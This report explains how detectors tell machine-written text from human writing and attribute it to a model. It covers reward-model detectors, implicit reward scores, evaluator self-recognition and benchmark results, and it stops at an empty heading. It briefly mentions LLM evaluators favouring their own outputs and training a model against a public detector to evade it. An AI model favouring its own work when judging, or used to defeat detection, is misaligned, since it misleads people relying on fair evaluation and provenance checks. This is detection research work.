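# Detecting which language model produced a text: shared reward models and evaluator self-recognition

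## The three questions a detector can answer about who wrote a text

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. Its output can pass for a person's, and teachers, editors and peer reviewers now often want to know whether a person or a program wrote a text. Research on this problem has two main branches. Detection means deciding whether a person or some language model wrote a text. Attribution means identifying the lab, model family or exact model that produced a machine-written text. Both rely on unintended traces in a model's output. Watermarking, in which a provider deliberately inserts a signal while the model writes, is a different method and is outside the scope of this report.

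In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude, a model made by Anthropic, whether a story by a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was AI-generated. Granta publishes the prize's winning stories on its website, and there was speculation that AI had written at least part of this one. According to a statement by Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but added that a few oddly specific passages suggested otherwise. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) notes that the writer was cleared of misconduct and the story went on to win the overall prize.

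Three questions about who wrote a text are often confused: whether a person or a model wrote it, whether a particular model wrote it, and which of many models wrote it. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), calls the first detection, a choice between two classes, and the third attribution, a choice among many. For the second it uses authorship verification, an older term from the study of human writing. Granta asked Claude the first question. Claude's verdict would have fitted a story from any model, so it doesn't show that Claude recognised its own work.

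A very short text might read, "Time is a river that never waits for us to learn to swim." In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 (80.5%) compared time to a river. The researchers collected no human answers to the same prompt, so the true ratio between models and people is unknown. If one person in five also compared time to a river, models would do so about four times as often, and the word "river" would multiply the odds that a machine wrote the sentence by about four. But if two models both write "river" 80% of the time, the word doesn't change the odds between them.

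So a teacher who gets a yes to detection would learn that the pupil did not write the sentence, but not which of the 15 models did. A yes to verification, such as "Claude wrote it", is more useful because it names the author and also answers the detection question. A no is of little use, because a person or any of the other models might have written the sentence. An answer to the attribution question gives a name, but its value depends on which names were available. Huang and colleagues distinguish closed problems, where the true author is certain to be on the list of candidates, from open ones, where the author may be missing. A method that must choose among five model families will pick one of the five even when a pupil wrote the sentence. It also matters how specific the name is, since the lab is much easier to identify than the exact model. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus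 5.5 named the correct lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In 132 of the 750 answers, the model offered several metaphors instead of choosing one, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that habit concentrated in five of the 15 models. The habit would therefore help narrow down which model wrote an answer, whereas the river metaphor does not. Other data also contain both shared and model-specific traces. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of open-ended answers in 13 languages, reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, while most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. Attribution has to rely on the differences among models, which are smaller than the differences between models and people that detection can use.

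### From base model to aligned model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they split an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) gives a base model from Meta the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, which developers trained further from the same base model, answers in two sentences with the name and the dates of the presidency.

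That further training, alignment, usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token but now on examples of questions with good answers. Preference training follows. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model: a language model with a final layer that gives a text a single number, estimating how much people would prefer it. The usual rule for turning two such numbers into a predicted choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

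P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and anyone using it as a detector must set the threshold by testing it on real texts.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, write the goal as a sum of two parts:

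maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, typically the base model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will learn to exploit its errors. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which learns from the same human choices without a separate reward model, and many now add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style.

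Training on human preferences could leave a trace common to many models. Each lab has its own data and its own reward model, but the people who rank the answers probably like much the same things, such as clarity, politeness and a tidy structure. If every lab trains its models to produce text that these people prefer, the models' outputs should drift in roughly the same direction, and an unusually high score from any decent reward model becomes a reason to suspect that a model wrote the text. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) builds a detector on this idea and conjectures that aligned models share similar training recipes, while human writers have very different backgrounds. The more alike alignment makes the models, the better one detector can work for all of them, but the less their common trace can help identify which one wrote the text.

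### Measuring a text and measuring a detector

Most methods start from token probabilities. Suppose the text is "Time is a river" and some model, reading from left to right, gives its four tokens the probabilities 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplied together they give 1/256, or about 0.004, the probability of the whole text under that model. For a full page the product would be vanishingly small, so researchers add up logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

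log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where each term is the log-probability of one token given everything before it. In the example it comes to −5.55 with natural logarithms. Longer texts get lower totals simply because they have more tokens, so comparisons often use the average per token, here −1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity turned into something easier to picture: exp(1.39) = 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A low perplexity means that the model found the text expected. Another model may find the same text surprising, so the figure always belongs to a text and a model together.

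Entropy measures how uncertain a model's prediction is, regardless of which token actually comes next. It is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. If the model assigns 0.5 to "river" after "Time is a", and 0.25 each to "thief" and "weaver", the entropy is 1.04. If it assigns 0.98 to "river" and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.11 because the model is more confident. The entropy would still be 0.11 if the writer chose "thief", even though that token would be very surprising at a probability of 0.01.

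A detector turns measurements like these, or a reward, into one score per text. The remaining terms describe how well those scores separate human texts from machine texts. The AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. For example, if three human texts score 1, 2 and 4 and three machine texts score 3, 5 and 6, the machine text scores higher in eight of the nine human-machine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing would give 50%.

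However, a user has to set a threshold before accusing anyone. Flagging everything above 2.5 catches all three machine texts, a true-positive rate of 100%, but also flags one of the three human texts, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 4.5 cuts the false-positive rate to zero but also cuts the true-positive rate to 67%. The AUROC is 89% at either threshold, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a detector is safe to use on students.

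When most texts are human-written, even a small false-positive rate can make a large share of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose a university checks 1,000 human essays and 50 machine-written ones with a detector that has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 machine-written essays and 10 human ones, so one accusation in five is false. The best current systems flag far fewer human texts. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English texts whose human authorship they could trust. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given a plain prompt, flagged one. Carbon also caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Its flag rate rose to 0.5% on 812 news articles published after its release, all of which Pangram had labelled human, though some may not have been written by people.

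### Whether alignment really leaves a common trace

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their aligned counterparts continue the same human-written openings. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so that detectors could not use length as a clue. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the aligned continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

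Those enormous gaps have two possible explanations. Base models may write more like people, or the detectors may have been trained on little text from base models, which few people use for writing. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) offers some support for the second explanation. Its detector was trained on text from a base model and seven tuned variants, and it reached 97.33% accuracy on the base model's text and 100% on some of the aligned variants. Alignment made the text easier to detect, but the base model's text was still detectable.

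A much simpler method supports the same conclusion. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) looked only at 97 features of punctuation, formatting and spacing, not at the words. Across five model families, and with spaces and line breaks removed, their AUROC averaged 77% for base models and 92% for the tuned versions, although one family, Llama 2, showed no gain. To test whether the trace carries over from one company's models to another's, they trained a classifier only on human posts and the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It reached between 85% and 97% on every later flagship model they tried. This is close to direct evidence of a shared trace, at least in typography, though a writer can remove typographic traces in seconds.

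It is less clear whether the reward creates the trace. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared versions of the same models saved after each stage of alignment. They found that a model's answers to an open-ended prompt already read like paraphrases of one another after instruction tuning, before any reward was used. They then tried to teach a base model a new habit by tuning it on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models probably learn such preferences in pretraining and that alignment reveals or strengthens them. Their experiments measure how much a model repeats itself, not how far it departs from human writing, so preference training may still add a trace of its own. But a reward model that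 flags machine text may be responding partly to habits that did not come from training on a reward.

### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between reward models and self-recognition comes from a short passage in ReMoDetect. Earlier in 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had studied models used as evaluators, which score or compare texts, because they were worried that a model might favour its own work. They called a model's ability to tell its own output from other texts self-recognition, and its tendency to rate that output above equally good work self-preference. They did not claim that a model has any notion of itself. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of two other models and of people with 73.5% accuracy. Lee and colleagues cited this result and compared it with their own, observing that self-recognition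 can detect what a model itself has written, whereas a single reward model can detect the output of several aligned models.

Both halves of that sentence are fair, but they concern different questions. Self-recognition is verification, in which the suspected model judges whether it wrote the text. The claim about the reward model concerns only detection, which Lee and colleagues define as deciding whether a text comes from a human or a language model. Their detector returns one number, which is supposed to be high for both GPT-4 and Claude. Two of the three researchers, Hyunseok Lee and Jinwoo Shin, also co-wrote a later paper, *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *Who's Behind the Text?* groups reward scores with methods for detecting machine-made text and takes up attribution, the separate question of which model made it.

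An investigator could in principle use self-recognition for attribution by asking every candidate model whether it wrote the text. This requires access to all the candidates, which must also rarely misidentify one another's texts as their own. If one of ten candidates wrote the text, and each misidentifies 10% of the texts it did not write, the chance that at least one of the nine other models misidentifies this text is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, assuming independent errors.

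## Training one reward model to flag text from many aligned models

A detector built on a reward model needs no access to the suspected models and reads each text only once. Lee and colleagues got the idea from scoring texts with a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Texts by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus generally scored higher than human ones, although the reward model had not been trained for detection. The gap was wide for essays and stories and narrower for answers to biomedical questions, possibly because alignment training covers everyday writing better than expert writing. Three larger reward models also scored machine-written stories higher than human ones.

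ReMoDetect is the OpenAssistant model, trained further to widen this gap. It has about 500 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is very small for a language model.

### How the extra training works

An ordinary reward model learns from a prompt x, the answer that a person preferred, y_w, and the answer that the person rejected, y_l. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(r(x, y_w)) gives a shorter form of it:

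P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Training tries to make this probability high, which is the same as making the following loss low:

L_RM(x, y_w, y_l) = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and below 0.01 when it scores five points higher. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore dominate the training, while pairs it already separates well have little effect.

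Lee and colleagues keep this formula but label each pair by who wrote the answers instead of by which answer a person preferred. Their data come from HC3, a collection of questions on topics such as medicine and finance, with answers from both people and ChatGPT. In every pair, ChatGPT's answer is y_w and the human answer is y_l, even if the human answer is clearer and more accurate.

The obvious danger is that the model learns quirks of ChatGPT, or of HC3, that other models don't share. To limit this, Lee and colleagues use a technique called replay. Alongside the new pairs, they keep feeding the model examples from two datasets that went into the original reward model, and they penalize changes in the scores of those old examples:

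L_cont = L_RM(x, y_machine, y_human) + λ × d(r(x_old, y_old), r₀(x_old, y_old))

Here r₀ is the original reward model, r is the model in training, d is the distance between their scores, and λ is 0.01. If the score of one old answer moves from 2 to 5, the penalty is 0.03. This penalty is small enough that scores can still change a lot when that helps separate human and machine answers, but it discourages changes that don't help.

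The last addition is a set of texts that fall between the two classes. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, rephrased a randomly chosen half of the sentences in human answers from HC3. Lee and colleagues rank these mixed texts below ChatGPT's answers and above the original human ones. The Bradley-Terry formula handles only two texts at a time, so they split the ranking into three pairs, one of which is already part of L_cont:

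L_full = L_cont + 0.3 × L_RM(x, y_mixed, y_human) + 0.3 × L_RM(x, y_machine, y_mixed)

A model can use a few crude clues to separate answers written entirely by ChatGPT from those written entirely by humans. Mixed texts contain fewer of those clues, so ranking them correctly requires finer distinctions. The whole procedure takes only one pass over 2,200 training samples.

In Lee and colleagues' printed examples, a human story scores −6.01 and GPT-4 Turbo's story from the same opening scores 4.91. A human news report scores −1.70, and Claude 3 Opus's version of it scores 4.04. The two machine texts score within a point of each other even though the models come from different companies, so the score is useful for detecting machine text in general but not for identifying which model wrote it. The two human texts are more than four points apart. A threshold of −3 would work for the stories but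 would wrongly flag the human news report, so a user may need a different threshold for each kind of text.

### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Lee and colleagues trained one detector, ReMoDetect, and used it for all their main tests. The first set of tests covered six aligned models and three kinds of text: news reports, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and answers to biomedical questions. The detector's training data included text by ChatGPT and Llama 3 70B but none by GPT-4, Claude or Gemini.

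The main baseline was Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training on examples of human and machine text. It checks whether a language model gives the tokens in a text higher probability than the tokens such a model would typically have produced in the same places. The comparison also included GPTZero. The figures below are AUROCs in percent, averaged over the three kinds of text.

| Model that wrote the text | ReMoDetect | Fast-DetectGPT | GPTZero |
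|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.7 | 96.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97.9 | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.9 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.5 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 82.4 | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.6 | 92.6 | 95.7 |

ReMoDetect averaged 95.8% and Fast-DetectGPT 91.9%. The Claude 3 Opus result is the most convincing because that model comes from a different company than the two models that supplied the training text. ReMoDetect was also faster, scoring 300 news texts in 8.7 seconds, compared with 62.7 seconds for Fast-DetectGPT on the same graphics card.

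The exception is Gemini Pro, on whose news reports ReMoDetect reached only 74.5%, behind Fast-DetectGPT's 79.5%. Another table in the same paper gives 88.2% for Gemini's news reports but 71.6% for its stories, so it isn't clear which kind of text ReMoDetect did worse on. Its average for Gemini is about 82% in both tables.

In a second benchmark, MGTBench, however, ReMoDetect was almost perfect on Gemini Pro, scoring between 99.8% and 100% on essays, news and stories. Its average over the five models in that benchmark was 99.9%, compared with 95.2% for the best rival, plain log-likelihood. Lee and colleagues do not explain why Gemini Pro was hard to detect in one benchmark and easy in the other. The printed examples from the first benchmark begin with the human author's own words, which might pull a model towards human style, although the other five models remained easy to detect under the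 same conditions. An average over several models can therefore hide one on which the detector is much less reliable.

Lee and colleagues also tested the detectors on texts cut to between 30 and 210 words. On text by Claude 3 Opus, ReMoDetect reached 94.1% with 60 words, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 91.8% with 210. A paragraph may therefore be enough for a detector to rank machine text above human text most of the time, though the test did not measure how often a detector with a fixed threshold would flag human text as machine-written.

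### How much of the success comes from preference

ReMoDetect is subtitled "Reward Models Recognize Aligned LLM's Generations". In support, its introduction reports that the unmodified reward model reached an AUROC of 92.8% on text by GPT-4, but that figure covers only stories. Over all three kinds of text, the same model averaged 79.0%, which implies an average of about 72% on news and biomedical answers.

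Much simpler methods did better than the unmodified reward model. On the same GPT-4 texts, log-likelihood reached 82.1% and Fast-DetectGPT 90.6%. Log-likelihood also beat the reward model on texts from Llama 3 70B (93.5% to 80.9%) and Gemini Pro (79.2% to 64.1%). Unmodified reward scores carry information about whether a machine wrote a text, but they make a rather poor detector.

Lee and colleagues then added the parts of their method one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-4 text. The last column shows the share of machine texts each version detects when it wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

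| Version | AUROC | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched reward model | 79.0% | 16.7% |
| With training on human and ChatGPT pairs | 90.5% | 38.9% |
| With replay as well | 95.5% | 59.3% |
| With half-rephrased texts as well | 97.9% | 77.0% |

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 texts, 100 written by models and 900 by people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each version of the detector wrongly flags nine human texts. The full method also flags 77 of the machine texts, so about 10% of its flags are wrong. The untouched reward model flags only about 17 machine texts, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

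Even the better result is uncertain, because the test had only 150 human texts of each kind, and a false-positive rate of 1% amounts to one or two of them. The true rate could plausibly be 2%, in which case the editor would wrongly flag 18 people instead of nine. The 77.0% is also an average over three kinds of text, each with its own threshold. An editor who applied a single threshold to a mixed pile might do worse.

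How much preference contributes to detection depends on the measure. The untouched reward model's AUROC is already 29 points above guessing, and the extra training adds another 19, so preference appears to contribute more. Measured by texts caught, the untouched model accounts for 17 of the 77, and the rest comes from training on examples of human and machine text. This second measure matters more to anyone who has to act on the result.

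However, starting from a reward model may still matter. ChatGPT-Detector, an earlier system, was also trained on HC3, but it is an ordinary classifier that did not start from a reward model. On HC3 questions, it reached an AUROC of 96.7% even when Claude 3 wrote the answers. On Claude's stories, its AUROC fell to 24.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it usually scored the human story as more machine-like than Claude's. ReMoDetect reached 99.5% on the same stories, so something in its design generalized to a new kind of writing.

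The reward model's advantage could come from the knowledge of human preferences it started with, but it could also come from replay, the half-rephrased texts, the ranking loss or the different underlying language model, since the two detectors differ in all of these. The decisive experiment would give the same language model the same extra training, but without any preference training first, and measure how much worse it does. Lee and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

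Replay, which ties the model to its old reward scores, raised the share of texts caught from 38.9% to 59.3%. This is weak evidence in favour of preference. But almost any restraint on a model learning from a small dataset can help it generalise, so this gain, too, has two possible explanations.

Two other results fit less well with the idea that preference explains most of the detectors' performance. Before the extra training, a reward model with 7 billion parameters separated human and machine stories better than one with 2 billion from the same family, and Lee and colleagues suggested that larger reward models would make better detectors. After the extra training, the larger models had no advantage. Detectors that started from reward models with 500 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters averaged 95.8%, 94.6% and 95.6%, respectively.

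ReMoDetect also detects text from models aligned without a separate reward model. Microsoft's Phi-3 models learned from human choices through direct preference optimization, and ReMoDetect reached between 91.7% and 99.3% on their texts. The preference explanation predicts this, because the developers still trained the models towards what people prefer.

But ReMoDetect averaged 97.1% on a version of OLMo that had only gone through instruction tuning and had never learned from comparisons between answers, about the same as its 97.3% on Phi-3 medium. Lee and colleagues reply that the examples used in instruction tuning already reflect what people prefer. That is plausible, and it agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that a model's answers converge before any reward enters the training. But it also broadens "preference" to cover nearly everything that turns a base model into an assistant.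 The ReMoDetect paper doesn't include a test on base models, which would have helped here.

Later researchers have mostly treated ReMoDetect as a trained detector. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a software collection of 61 detectors for text, images and sound, lists it among the supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of human and machine work. This seems right, because most of ReMoDetect's practical performance comes from its training as a detector. Starting from a reward model probably helps, but the evidence that it is better than starting from an ordinary language model is indirect.

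To the extent that a detector relies on reader preference, it should also tend to give high scores to human texts that readers like very much, which risks false alarms. The human texts in the main tests were forum stories, news reports, essays and biomedical answers. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the better ones were more likely to be falsely flagged.

### Altered text and newer models

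A person can try to avoid detection by having a second model paraphrase the text. Lee and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter paraphrasing model. On text by Claude 3 Opus, ReMoDetect's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 91.1%, and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 92.6% to 81.6%. On GPT-4 text, ReMoDetect's AUROC fell from 97.9% to 87.2%.

Lee and colleagues think this relative robustness comes from the reward model, because changing some words should not greatly change how much people like a text. Their figures give this idea some support. On GPT-4 text, the unmodified reward model fell from 79.0% to 71.2%, losing about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Log-likelihood lost more than half its advantage, which makes sense because rephrasing directly changes the words' probabilities.

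Later tests by other researchers were harder. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (Khan and Andrews, 2026) compared ReMoDetect with several other detectors on disguised and mixed texts. It measured performance with a version of the AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On news reports, averaged over 11 ways of disguising machine text, ReMoDetect scored 0.577 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.741. On Reddit posts, ReMoDetect scored higher, with 0.687 against 0.649. ReMoDetect's best result was 0.754 on paraphrased text from the DetectRL benchmark, where it outperformed every other ready-made detector.

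Texts with both a human and a machine author were the hardest. ReMoDetect scored 0.509, barely better than guessing, when a model continued a text that a person had begun, and 0.580 when a model polished a person's text. These results are disappointing because the detector's training included half-rephrased human texts, although no method that Khan and Andrews tried scored above 0.7 in either case. It is also debatable whether a detector should flag a human text that a model only polished. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that statistical detectors did little better than guessing on rewritten and polished text, but caught text that a model had written from scratch comparatively easily. An overall AUROC therefore depends heavily on the mix of these kinds of text in the benchmark.

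Someone could also deliberately train a model to evade ReMoDetect. The detector is public, and it is a reward model, which developers use to train language models. Reversing the sign of its score would train a model to write text that the detector classifies as human. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar use of ReMoDetect in training, to make models write with more of the variety found in human texts. If that worked well, the detector would presumably be much worse at detecting text from the resulting models.

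The original tests also covered only models from 2023 and 2024. The clearest evidence on later models comes from *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese text. *C-ReD* applied the released version of ReMoDetect, without retraining, to film reviews, school essays, answers to questions, news and academic writing by nine models. The average AUROC ranged from 86.5% on news to 97.6% on answers to questions. On film reviews and answers to questions, ReMoDetect beat all 13 other detectors in the comparison.

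Those averages combine very different results for different models. Over the five kinds of text, ReMoDetect averaged about 99% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and 97% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It did worse on three models from 2025, averaging 89% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 86% on Qwen3 and 78% on DeepSeek-R1. On school essays by DeepSeek-R1 it scored 57.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

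Qing and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting DeepSeek-R1's text to the model's step-by-step reasoning, which they say makes its writing more coherent and human-like. This explanation fits poorly with the theory behind ReMoDetect, that alignment makes models detectable by making their text more likeable than human text. Under that theory, more coherent writing should, if anything, make a model easier to detect.

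The human texts probably don't explain this result. They were high-scoring essays from China's national college entrance examination, which a reward model might well rate highly, but ReMoDetect separated the same essays from those of GPT-3.5 Turbo with an AUROC of 99.3%. A simpler explanation is that the detector learned what ChatGPT sounded like in 2023 and works best on models that still sound similar.

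The results could have other explanations. All the texts were Chinese, while ReMoDetect's HC3 training used English answers, so the detector may have relied on cues that would matter less in English. DeepSeek-R1 may also not be typical of later models, because its developers put unusual weight on rewards for correct answers. A similar test in English would help separate the effects of language, training method and model age.

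Fast-DetectGPT, which ReMoDetect beat in 2024, also does poorly on some newer text. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on three newer English benchmarks. Its AUROC was 90.8% on one, 69.4% on another and 47.0% on GEN, whose eight generators include OpenAI's GPT-OSS models from 2025. Beating Fast-DetectGPT on 2024 models is therefore weak evidence that a detector works on current ones. Tang and colleagues did not include ReMoDetect in their main comparison.

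Detectors that learn from examples can be retrained on text from newer models. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical papers, added a little text by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to the training data of several detectors. The added text made up only about 1.5% of the total, but the retrained detectors did better on both models. ReMoDetect would be easy to retrain the same way, since it is small and originally needed only 2,200 training samples. There appears to be no published test of ReMoDetect, in its original form or retrained, on any model released in 2026.

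## Computing a reward score from a tuned model and its base model

A trained detector stays current only if someone keeps collecting text from new models and retraining it. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid training altogether with IRM (implicit reward model), which needs only an aligned model and the base model it came from. Developers have published many such pairs. The implicit reward is the log-probability that the aligned model gives a text minus the log-probability that the base model gives it. A high value means that alignment made the text more likely.

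### From the training goal to a formula

Preference training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL term, which measures drift from the base model. For a prompt x and the possible answers y, the best tuned model has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, π* is the same probability under the best tuned model, and r is the reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_base × exp(r / β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training goal equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ π*). Since β log Z(x) doesn't depend on the tuned model and a KL term is never negative, the goal is highest when the tuned model equals π*.

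Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of the answer's reward gives 1.36 for A and 0.5 for B, which sum to Z = 1.86. Dividing by Z gives the tuned model's probabilities, 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

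r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

In the example, the log ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and log Z is 0.62, so the formula returns the original rewards of 1 and 0. Someone who has both models can therefore recover the reward, up to a constant, without access to the reward model.

The constant is a problem, though. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, and it changes with the prompt. Liu and colleagues get around this by dropping the prompt. Every text then counts as an answer to the same empty prompt, so Z is the same for all of them. Leaving out a shared constant and a positive multiplier doesn't change how the texts rank, and what remains is the detection score:

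score(y) = log π_tuned(y) − log π_base(y)

For example, a tuned model might give the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, while its base model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25. The ratios are 2, 1.25 and 0.8, and their natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and −0.22. The score is the sum of these logarithms, about 0.69. The whole text has a probability of 0.06 under the tuned model and 0.03 under the base model, so alignment doubled it.

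A text with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.003 would get the same score, although both probabilities are ten times lower. This is the main advantage over plain log-likelihood. *Alignment Imprint* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple sentence by a person can be more probable than a complex passage by a machine. Subtracting the base model's log-probability removes much of the effect of how ordinary the content is.

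### What the score leaves out

IRM scores a text without its prompt, which makes the method practical, because a teacher checking an essay rarely knows what the pupil typed into a chatbot. But people reward an answer in large part for answering the question, and IRM gives a clear explanation of volcanoes the same score whether or not the prompt asked for one.

The derivation is also weaker for an empty prompt. Preference training moves the model towards π* on the prompts in its training data, and developers have little reason to include an empty one, so the formula may not hold even roughly.

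There is a further difficulty with the word "reward". Wu, Huang and colleagues work through both stages of alignment and find that the log ratio is a sum:

log π_tuned(y) − log π_base(y) = R(y) / β + V(y) − C

R is the reward from preference training, V is the style and format that instruction tuning adds, and C is a constant. IRM cannot separate R from V. The same derivation applies to almost any pair of models, because the "reward" can be defined as whatever the second round of training made more likely. If a developer tuned a model to write like a pirate, its implicit reward would measure how much a text reads like a pirate's writing. The derivation gives the score a meaning under ideal training, but only experiments can show whether the score has much to do with human preference, or whether it detects machine text.

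### Results on DetectRL

Most of the evidence comes from *DetectRL*, a benchmark by Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024). They collected scientific abstracts, news reports, stories and Yelp reviews that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and had four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2 Bison, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B) write texts of the same kinds. They then made detection harder by prompting for a more human style, paraphrasing the machine texts, adding misspellings and word substitutions, and mixing in sentences by people or other models.

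Liu and colleagues summarize each detector's performance as the mean of 13 results, four AUROCs and nine F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. Because the mean mixes the two metrics, 50% does not correspond to guessing, as it would for an AUROC. The table also gives two AUROCs, one averaged over the four source models and one for Claude Instant alone. All figures are percentages.

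| Detector | Mean of 13 results | AUROC, four source models | AUROC, Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM with Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Binoculars with Llama-3.2-1B | 87.7 | 92.1 | 81.4 |
| ReMoDetect | 85.9 | 90.4 | 82.3 |
| Log-likelihood, tuned Llama-3.2-1B | 77.5 | 79.7 | 59.1 |
| ReMoDetect's untouched reward model | 69.0 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 49.1 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
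| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 38.1 | 46.2 | 36.7 |

Binoculars is the most informative comparison because it uses the same two Llama models as IRM, so the four-point difference between them must come from the formula. Binoculars divides the perplexity of a text by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other. Both methods reach about 99% on unaltered machine text, but IRM does better on altered text. Its AUROC is 98.0% on paraphrased text, compared with 90.6% for Binoculars, and 95.7% on text with misspellings and substitutions, compared with 88.6%.

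Subtracting the base model's log-likelihood also improves detection substantially. Log-likelihood alone averages 66.4% with the base Llama model and 77.5% with the tuned one, both well below IRM.

ReMoDetect, which Lee and colleagues had trained mainly on ChatGPT's answers, reached 97.1% on unaltered text but only 88% to 89% on paraphrased, misspelled and mixed text. Its results also varied by subject, from 98.1% on stories to 80.7% on news.

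Liu and colleagues write that IRM outperforms supervised methods, but ReMoDetect is the only supervised detector in their tables. In Wu, Zhan and colleagues' results, an ordinary classifier trained on DetectRL texts averaged 93.0%, slightly more than IRM, but it had the advantage of learning from the same four source models. When they trained it on one kind of writing and tested it across all four, its F1 averaged 83.0%, while IRM reached 90.2% with a threshold set on a different kind of writing. Users with plenty of labelled text like the text they want to check might reasonably choose the classifier, but others would do better with IRM.

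### Why good reward models can be poor detectors

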